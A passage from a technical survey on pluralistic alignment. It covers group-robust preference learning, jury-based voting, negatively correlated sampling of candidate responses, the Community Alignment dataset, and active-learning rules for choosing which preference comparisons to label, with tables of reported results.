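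Brodkey and colleagues instead compare the welfare each group gets with the best that group could get. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, a "lottery" gives each response a probability of being shown. A group's welfare is the average value its members get from the responses they see. Its distortion is the welfare it would get from the single lottery that is best for it, divided by the welfare it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under that lottery, and 2 means it gets half as much welfare.

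The algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and shows each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the groups they belong to. When a user makes a comparison, the algorithm makes an update for each of their groups. This handles overlapping groups without training a separate policy for every combination of groups, which could mean up to 64 policies for six groups.

With enough comparisons, the distortion for every group is at most

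(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. Values run from 0 to 1, and someone who values A by d more than B picks A with probability σ(b × d).

| b | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Guaranteed share of the group's best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

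The guarantee weakens as people's choices become less noisy. When choices are noisy, people choose more consistently the more they care, so the choice frequencies show how much they care. Someone who always picks their favourite gives the same answer whether the difference matters a lot or hardly at all. No algorithm can guarantee more in the worst case, when the group labels carry no information about preferences. But if nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy may move far enough from its reference to reflect this, the distortion approaches 1.

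The proof requires the developer to name the groups in advance and to know each user's groups both in training and in use. The training users must be a random sample of the people the model will serve, and each must give one comparison. Everyone must also follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same b, although their tastes can differ in any way.

The number of comparisons needed can also be very large. With four responses, six groups and the settings in the experiment below, the formula requires about 190,000 comparisons from a group to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no other lottery beats the policy by more than 10 percentage points in that group.

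The results were much better than this guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data and measured welfare from other people's ratings. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one lottery that no other lottery beats on average across the whole population. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did better when preferences were ignored than under Nash learning.

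In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" on behalf of different personas. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with group information, 1.36 for the Nash method and 1.74 for a random choice. Both tests involved choosing among fixed options, not training a language model to write for the groups.

### Letting a jury choose

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, described earlier, doesn't require information about the user's group either. For each prompt, a language model generates several candidate answers, and the jury of personal reward models votes to select one for all users.

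Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. Language models often write several nearly identical answers, and this rule keeps those answers from splitting the vote.

The choice of voting rule matters most when the jurors disagree. Freedman simulated juries of 30 people with the values of the 16th, 20th or 21st century and gave them three questions. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer under instant-runoff voting, and most often chose the 20th-century jury's favourite under Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking.

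The developer recruits new jurors at regular intervals and drops the oldest, so that the jury keeps up with changing values. If the population's values move by at most δ per interval and jurors serve for ω intervals, outdated jurors add an error of at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With δ = 0.02 and ω = 5, that is 0.04. A shorter term reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well. Mistakes in the personal reward models also add error.

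In the simulation, models fitted to a juror's comparisons ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. But Freedman set the six moral dimensions and each century's values by hand, so the test doesn't show that the method can learn such dimensions from real people or follow real changes in their values.

A representative jury also doesn't necessarily protect minorities. With only two candidates, all four voting rules reduce to a majority vote, and a jury split 60 to 40 will always choose the majority's answer, which is the outcome max-min training was designed to prevent.

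### When to use one policy

A single robust policy makes sense when users are anonymous, when asking about their group would be intrusive, or when everyone will read the same reply. It works best if the groups want compatible things and the main problem is that some gave too little feedback or have preferences that are harder to learn. Otherwise, the added complexity of robust training may bring little benefit.

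If the groups want different answers and users are willing to say which group they belong to, adaptation is usually better. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both types alike has an average welfare of 0.5, while a policy that uses each user's type can reach 1.

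Robust training can only change how the groups share that loss. In the 60 to 40 example, a policy that always writes X matches the majority's choice 90% of the time and the minority's 20%, or 62% overall. Writing X and Y equally often brings both groups, and therefore the overall figure, to 50%. The developer has to make a value judgement about whether that is fairer.

The policy could also reply with a question about what the user wants, or give both answers in one reply. Preference training can favour such a reply only if it is among the candidates that people compare.

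## Writing candidate responses that reveal group differences

People can only choose between the responses they see, which data collectors usually get by sampling a language model several times. If every sample reflects the same values, the labels can't show that groups hold different values, and no adaptation method can learn those differences from the labels.

A pair of responses reveals a difference between groups when the responses differ in a trait the groups value differently. Suppose a fully religious answer gains 2 points of reward from religious users and loses 2 points from secular users. If two candidates are equally religious and otherwise alike, both groups choose each one half the time. If response A is instead 0.9 religious on a scale from 0 to 1 and response B is 0.1, the reward gap is 1.6 for religious users and −1.6 for secular users. Under the Bradley-Terry model, religious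 users then choose A 83% of the time and secular users choose it 17% of the time. An active learner can select a pair like this only if someone has already written it, so data collection has to start with writing the candidates.

### What people chose and what models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models produce the range of answers that people want. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each.

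One response was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. Most prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values stress religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and individual choice.
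- Survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values favour autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

People's choices were spread widely along both scales, with most people near the middle, and the spread looked much the same in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues attribute this similarity to the everyday, non-political prompts. A developer who grouped these people by country would have found few differences to adapt to.

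The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 commercial and open models, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

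The 41% figure excludes cases where people chose Llama's default answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Including those choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but many people still preferred survival values, and opinion on the traditional scale stayed balanced. The survey therefore shows that model responses don't reflect preferences many people hold, but it doesn't show that 59% of people dislike what models write.

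### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often, is a common way to get more varied responses. It changes the wording more reliably than the values the responses express. When Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures between 0 and 1, the range of values did not grow steadily with temperature. At a temperature of 1, averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four responses included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one survival response.

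Drawing more samples is also inefficient. If the chance were the same for every prompt, a 15% chance of a traditional response in a set of four would mean about a 4% chance per sample. A collector would need about 23 samples for a 60% chance of getting one, and would then have to find it among 22 near-duplicates.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Ordinary sampling draws each candidate independently, so the model can't take account of what it has already written. For a prompt x, the probability of a set of four responses is

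P(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ | x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x) × P(y₃|x) × P(y₄|x)

In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues do this by having a model write the whole set in one pass, so that each response depends on the earlier ones:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ | x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × P(y₄|x, y₁, y₂, y₃)

Here x also includes the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a formatting rule for separating them. The instruction doesn't name any values.

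The table summarises what GPT-4o wrote when a user said they were procrastinating and asked to chat.

| Four independent samples | One negatively correlated set |
|---|---|
| Agrees and asks what is on the user's mind | Agrees, since the user may need a break or some company |
| Agrees and asks what the user is putting off | Suggests talking through the task instead |
| Agrees and says that everyone procrastinates | Suggests five minutes of work, since chatting may be another delay |
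| Agrees and says that discussing the task can help | Agrees, since life isn't all about productivity |

A choice from the first column mostly reveals which phrasing someone prefers, while a choice from the second can show whether they want company or a push to get back to work.

This method raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. It doesn't always work, though. Given the same request to chat, Qwen2.5-72B wrote four responses that all welcomed a break.

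*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin et al., 2025) compared three ways of generating candidates: sampling each one separately, listing them all in one pass, and writing them one at a time with the earlier ones in view. Under equal budgets, the last two methods gave more varied responses than separate sampling, with similar quality. However, the study measured variety in wording and in the steps of a computation, not in values.

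### Whether the preferences become easier to learn

To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate responses. The first came from independent samples of Llama 3.3 70B, the second from PRISM's original responses by 21 models, and the third from negatively correlated sampling with Llama 3.3 70B alone. A GPT-4o judge then picked the response in each set that best fit a given value, as a rater who cared only about that value might.

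The researchers trained models on these choices and tested them on 608 other prompts. The table shows how often the judge found that Llama 3.1 8B fitted the value better after fine-tuning and DPO than before. A result of 50% means no change.

| Value to learn | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
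| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Having one model write sets of contrasting responses was more useful than sampling responses independently from 21 models. The contrasting responses helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which models already favour, because a preference for these values also cannot be detected when all four responses share them.

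The gains were smaller for few-shot prompting, which gave the model ten prompts with their chosen responses. With negatively correlated candidates, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 52.5% for traditional values and 42.8% for survival values, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 58.5% and 53.0%. The examples left out the rejected responses, so the models could not compare them with the chosen ones.

The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the comparison between candidate sets is fair even if the judge misreads some values. But this setup doesn't show how well the methods learn from inconsistent human choices. Zhang and colleagues are less confident that their sampling method helps than that ordinary sampling fails, because they tested their method on only two value scales.

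### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers then used negatively correlated sampling to collect preferences from real people. Community Alignment, the resulting public dataset, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. The conversations are in English, Hindi, Portuguese, Italian and French, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

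Participants first responded to prompts written in advance, then wrote their own about something that mattered to them. For each opening prompt, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three contrasting responses and one default response, and in later turns all four were contrasting. Participants were told to give their personal opinions instead of following a rubric, which avoids the problem that Chen and colleagues found in older datasets. For 44% of comparisons, participants also explained their choice.

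At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts. In most preference datasets, each person sees different candidates, so an apparent difference between groups may come from the prompts. With shared candidates, a collector can compare the groups' choices directly, test voting rules on real disagreement, or calculate the share of people who chose each response. Those shares have the same form as the poll results that Group Preference Optimization learns from, but they measure choices among free-text responses.

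Ten people still give only a rough estimate for one prompt. If six of them choose a response, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 31% to 83%, and dividing the ten into groups leaves even less data for each estimate. Group differences will be clearer across many prompts than on any single one. The instructions for generating the shared prompts also excluded politics and human rights, among other subjects, so there is the least overlap on subjects where people may disagree most.

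The participants are not a representative sample of their countries. All of them had to know some English, and most had education beyond secondary school. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

### What later studies found in the data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. The method takes the difference between the text embeddings of two responses and trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe that difference with a few of 32 features. A language model then names each feature. These steps require no preference labels, so people collecting data can check how candidate responses differ before paying anyone to label them.

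PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to discuss their values. But PRISM's candidate responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in topic and values, such as luxury versus budget recommendations.

Asking a model for responses with diverse values doesn't make them vary in every respect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much responses agreed with the user. In 70% of Community Alignment pairs, both responses agreed with the user to the same degree. Someone collecting preference data to learn which groups prefer to be contradicted would have to ask the model for candidates that differ in how much they agree with the user.

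Contrasting candidates also don't guarantee that a model can learn individual tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part. It fits both to data from 200 English-language participants in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part predicted choices about three percentage points better than an existing reward model, but the personal part added nothing measurable. For 60 new users, adapting to 5 pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 pairs gave no gain over the shared part.

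The method did recover personal preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data and in PRISM, so it could find them. But it used only one reward model's embeddings and could have missed preferences that were weaker or that those embeddings represent poorly. Movva and colleagues did improve predictions on Community Alignment by fitting personal weights to selected features. Neither result shows whether preferences would be easier to learn for groups, where many people's labels can be pooled.

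Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the released code for LoRe, the best method in the earlier PRISM comparison. The code added extra brackets and quotation marks to rejected responses, so a model could identify them by their punctuation. Fixing this cut accuracy from about 98% to 59% in their runs. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had also affected the published results, so LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM is not reliable evidence.

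Results for whole countries are mixed. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had language models turn survey answers into prompts with two contrasting responses, one of which matched the respondent's values. They compared DPO training on these synthetic pairs with training on Community Alignment. Community Alignment moved a model moderately closer to India's cultural profile but didn't help for Brazil. Indian evaluators chose the PLURAL model's response as more typical of their country's values 62% of the time, and Brazilian evaluators did so 52% of the time. This comparison was a demanding test for Community Alignment because its participants had stated their personal preferences, not judged what was typical of their country.

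### Exaggerated disagreement and unwanted responses

Contrasting candidate responses can make a population look more divided than it is. Suppose 80% of people would choose a model's default answer, 10% a religious one and 10% a secular one. If the data collector offers only the religious and secular answers, people may split evenly between them, even though most would have chosen the default.

The simplest safeguard is to keep a default or balanced answer in the set and report how often each group picks it. A collector can also let people say they have no preference, and show some of them the same set again later to see whether they repeat their choice. To test an apparent difference between groups, the collector can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often chance produces a gap at least as large. Sometimes the groups will turn out to be alike. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment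 in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as an advantage of using observed choices, since they let a system preserve such similarity instead of forcing every group to appear distinct.

Asking a model for diverse responses can also produce some that hardly anyone wants. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points after controlling for length, and this feature appeared in 13% of comparisons. If every group rejects such responses equally, the labels provide little information about how the groups differ.

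An unpopular response may still matter to a minority, so a collector should check each group's choices before dropping it. Ten labels are too few to decide, because if 10% of a group wants a response, there is a 35% chance that none of ten members will pick it. With 30 members, that chance falls to about 4%.

A collector can also let participants describe a different response when none of the candidates suits them, as Zhang and colleagues did in a pilot with about 200 people per country before their main survey. These descriptions can reveal preferences that the candidates leave out, and the collector can turn them into candidates for the next round.

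## Choosing which comparisons to label

Four candidate responses to a prompt give six possible comparisons, so 10,000 prompts give 60,000 comparisons, and few developers can pay people to judge them all. Active learning is meant to select the most informative comparisons for labeling. Nearly all the research on this treats raters as one population with one set of preferences, which causes problems when groups disagree.

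### The active learning loop

The learner repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts with two or more responses to each, either from a stored dataset or freshly sampled from the current policy.
2. Score the possible comparisons with an acquisition rule.
3. Send the highest-scoring ones to people, or to a language model that stands in for them.
4. Add the answers to the labelled data and retrain the reward model or policy.
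5. Go back to step 1 until the query budget runs out.

Retraining after every label would take too long, so learners collect labels in batches. The selection rule scores the whole batch with the same model, so the top 100 comparisons may be near-copies of each other, in which case labeling the first few would make the rest unnecessary.

The responses can come from a fixed pool or be newly generated. In a fixed pool, people have already judged every comparison, and the researchers reveal a label only when the learner selects that comparison, but the responses come from older models. New responses reflect the policy's current output, but nobody has judged them yet, so experiments usually rely on an AI judge.

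### Uncertain prompts and confident mistakes

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If a model predicts that a person will choose response A with probability p, the entropy of that choice in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the model's prediction is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, and 0 when the model is certain. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule, picks the comparisons with the highest entropy, which are those with a predicted reward gap closest to zero.

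Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, measure the entropy of the generated text instead of the choice between responses. They estimate the predictive entropy of a prompt x by averaging −log π(y|x) over responses y sampled from the policy π (eight in their experiments). A high value means the policy could answer in many different ways, but it doesn't show which answers people would like.

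Their other score does use preferences. It is the reward margin, the gap between the rewards that DPO implicitly assigns to two responses:

margin = |r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)|, where r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs with the largest margins, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They want to find pairs that the policy ranks wrongly by a large margin, because those have the most effect on the DPO update. At a margin of 2.2, a pair gets a weight of 0.9 in the update if the policy ranked it wrongly and 0.1 if it ranked it correctly. A pair with a margin of zero gets 0.5 either way. Large-margin pairs therefore have a higher average weight than zero-margin pairs only if the policy ranks more than half of them wrongly, so this argument fits the start of training best.

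The tests of the rules used two models with about 800 million parameters, one continuing film reviews and the other summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. Each batch had 128 comparisons, and each model restarted from its original weights after every batch. The table shows win rates against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for the Reddit posts.

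| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On summaries, the margin rule did as well with 256 labels as random selection with 512. The rules did not clearly differ after the first batch, because the policy had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone, because entropy takes extra computation and didn't help consistently.

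GPT-4 is an unusually consistent rater, giving the same answer more than 90% of the time when the researchers asked it twice about the same pair. With human raters, an apparent confident mistake by the policy may instead be a rater's error or the real preference of someone from another group.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that the model has seen too little data or that people really are split. More labels help only in the first case. To tell the two apart, a learner can train an ensemble, several models that fit the same labels but may differ elsewhere, and compare their predictions. The expected information gain from a label is

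gain = H(average of the members' predictions) − average of H(each member's prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew which member was right. Consider two ensembles with two members each:

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average prediction | Average of the members' entropies | Information gain |
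|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both rows, so uncertainty sampling can't distinguish them. In the first row, both members predict 0.5, so the answer gives no reason to trust one over the other. In the second, a choice of A moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of the first member.

This rule is often called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found that it chose too many similar comparisons when it bought labels in batches. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term:

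score = information gain + weight × diversity of the labelled prompts once this one is added

The diversity term comes from text embeddings. A prompt scores highly if few others resemble it and few of its neighbours have labels. The learner updates this term after each pick within a batch, but recomputes the information gain only after retraining. The ensemble takes little compute because its members are small networks that share the embeddings of one frozen language model.

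Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on a pool of 92,858 human-judged comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict new choices equally well. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training pool, it needed 68% fewer. Choosing comparisons by information gain alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, although it helped on the news articles. The reduction in labels on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

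The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven comparisons per prompt, so avoiding repeats probably helped more than it would in a more varied pool. Melo and colleagues also warn that the diversity term can favour nonsensical prompts if their embeddings are spread out. They trained only reward models and left the effect on a policy to future work.

### Optimal design

Optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It looks for the comparisons that best pin down the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a response's embedding, and let z be the embedding of response A minus that of response B. The information matrix adds up what the labelled comparisons reveal about the weights:

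M = λI + Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ, summed over the labelled comparisons

Here p is the predicted probability that a person chooses A, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps M invertible. A larger determinant of M means a smaller region in which the true weights probably lie. The D-optimal rule picks the comparison that increases the determinant most. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z, so the learner can rank candidates without recalculating the determinant for each one.

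Suppose responses differ only in length and formality, and most past comparisons were about length. M might then have 9 on the diagonal for length, 1 for formality, and zeros elsewhere, giving a determinant of 9. Two new pairs each have p = 0.5. The responses in the first pair differ only by one unit of length, and labeling it would raise the determinant to 9.25 × 1 = 9.25. Those in the second differ only by one unit of formality, and labeling it would raise the determinant to 9 × 1.25 = 11.25, so the rule picks the second pair.

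*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related rule. Across all prompts, its learner picks the pair with the largest √(zᵀM⁻¹z), which measures how uncertain the predicted reward gap is. In the example, this is 0.33 for the length pair and 1 for the formality pair.

They also prove that random selection can fail. In their construction, every prompt depends on the same feature, and one prompt also depends on a second. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, the learner will probably never see that prompt, and it has at least a 98% chance of learning the wrong preference for it. For the active method, the bound on the worst error falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels halves the bound.

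The proof measures a learner's performance on its worst prompt, so a model that gets 9,999 prompts right and one wrong still fails. A developer who cares about average quality could accept that model. The strict measure makes more sense if the prompt it gets wrong matters most to a small group. Das and colleagues also report that their method beat random selection in experiments with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B.

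Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that rules like these spend labels on questions already settled. If a reward gap lies somewhere between 1 and 5, its size is very uncertain, but A is clearly the better response. If the gap lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the range is narrower but the winner is unknown. They rank comparisons by

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward gap|

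The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the learner labels the second. In one constructed case, each of d comparisons depends on a separate feature. One comparison has a small true gap ε, and the rest have a true gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is proportional to d/ε² for a rule based on width alone and to d + 1/ε² for this scoring rule. With 100 comparisons and a smallest gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

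On a fixed pool of human choices about helpful and harmless answers, the new rule gave more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and Das and colleagues' rule. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. The reward models trained with the new rule also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, though some confidence intervals included zero. The learner trained only a linear layer on frozen embeddings, as the theory assumes, so the test gives little evidence about how the rule would perform when training a whole model.

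### Large differences in quality

A good set of comparisons for training a reward model may be a poor one for training a policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules for both purposes in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models, used each rule to choose one pair, and used a language model as the judge. An ensemble predicted the quality of each response and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction.

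Two new rules look for pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible sets of scores from the ensemble, then picks the best response according to one set and the worst according to the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's confidence interval to the bottom of the other's.

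The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model improved after DPO, averaged over four benchmarks, and how much a reward model improved on a separate benchmark. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
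| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Largest against smallest Qwen 3 model, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset. Not all active learning reduces the labels needed, since choosing the most uncertain pair or two strong responses produced worse policies than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a comparison between two similarly good answers gives DPO a weak and noisy signal.

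The method in the last row pairs answers from Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It produced a better policy than every active method without using any labels, but it did much worse for the reward model and with two alternatives to DPO.

A large difference in quality between two answers can make a comparison less useful for group adaptation. Nearly everyone will prefer a capable model's answer to a tiny model's, and Kobalczyk and colleagues showed that pairs on which all users agree don't help to tell users apart. A rule that selects pairs with a large gap in score under a pooled reward model could systematically exclude the comparisons that groups disagree about.

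*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to select prompts. The method samples several responses to a prompt, uses an existing reward model to estimate the probability that each response would be chosen over each other one, and calculates the variance of these probabilities. The variance is near 0 if the responses are about equally good and can reach 0.25 if some are much better than others. The paper proves that DPO can make only small updates on prompts with low variance.

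On one dataset, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 36.2%, compared with 34.9% for a random half. Training on only the top 10% gave an uncorrected win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for training on all the prompts. But Guo and colleagues didn't test a random 10%, so it's unclear how much of this gain came from choosing the prompts well and how much from training on less data.

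### When random selection wins

The strongest evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which first picks prompts with high entropy and then picks response pairs with large margins. The policies were newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters that wrote fresh responses throughout training. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

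Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 as the judge, for example, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per cycle, about 181 seconds instead of 9. It brought no consistent gain here to justify the extra computing time, which can be worthwhile when it saves expensive human labels.

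Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned so much that random samples of their responses provide a strong enough signal, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

Active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from losing general ability when it was trained for harmlessness. With random selection, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another, but with active selection it barely changed. The averages cover three runs whose results varied enormously, which suggests that some runs collapsed while others were fine. In one collapse, the model returned only empty answers, yet its win rate rose above 70% because the reward model scored them highly.

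This protection wasn't reliable. On the instruction-following task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with active selection under the weakest judge, but gained 1.1 with random selection. Under another judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with either method. Checking a model's general abilities during training would be a more direct safeguard.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other as much as they seem to.

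| Study | Responses | Rule | Who labelled | Result compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Fresh, from policies under 1 billion parameters | High entropy, large margin | GPT-4 | Win rates mostly 1 to 6 points higher |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed pool | Information gain and diverse prompts | People | Equally good reward model with 33% or 68% fewer labels |
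| Zhao and Jun | Fixed pool | Remaining uncertainty | People | More accurate reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Generated by 30 other models | Large plausible gap in quality | A language model | Better policy with one-sixth of the labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh, from policies of up to 7 billion parameters | High entropy, then large margin | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

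The two fixed-pool studies are the best evidence that active learning can reduce the number of human labels needed, but this evidence applies only to reward models. The result from *ActiveUltraFeedback* depends on having responses of very different quality to choose from. When a policy samples its own responses, their quality varies less, which may be why selecting for large margins helped so little in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

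Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their results are not evidence against information gain, diversity or optimal design. The results do weaken the case for the rule they tested, because the earlier gains came from older and smaller models. A developer who wants to use that rule with a current model should first compare it with random selection in a small trial.

### Mistaking disagreement for uncertainty

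*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind standard active learning: each item has one true label, annotators give that label without error, and all items cost the same to label. The first assumption fails when groups have different preferences. Some disagreement is noise from careless mistakes or unclear instructions, but *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as a signal that developers should record and analyse.

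Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same pair. Members of the first choose A 90% of the time, and members of the second choose it 10% of the time. A pooled learner sees A win half the time. It will still predict 0.5 after 10,000 labels, and each type of rule then goes wrong in its own way:

- Uncertainty sampling gives the pair the maximum entropy of 1 bit, so it keeps buying labels for it.
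- Information gain falls to zero once every ensemble member predicts 0.5, so the learner drops the pair as if nobody cared which response they got.
- Rules that look for large margins or quality gaps skip the pair, because the predicted gap is zero.
- Zhao and Jun's remaining uncertainty shrinks but never reaches zero, since the confidence interval always includes a gap of zero. Their guarantees exclude this case by assuming that every pair has a true winner.

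Exact ties are rare, but partial splits also increase the number of labels needed. In the earlier example of a 60% majority that prefers X and a 40% minority that prefers Y, X wins 62% of pooled comparisons. In Zhao and Jun's analysis, the number of labels needed to find the winner of such a pair is roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − p) × gap²). This expression equals 17.7 for the pooled data, 2.3 for the majority and 3.3 for the minority. Finding the pooled winner therefore takes about three times as many labels as finding both groups' winners separately, and the pooled answer is wrong for the minority.

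Some active methods have also failed to beat random selection in experiments with disagreeing raters. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), information gain performed very badly at choosing texts for emotion labelling, while entropy and random selection remained stable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the active methods tested beat its random version on crowd-sourced preferences in control tasks. Neither paper shows that disagreement between groups caused these results.

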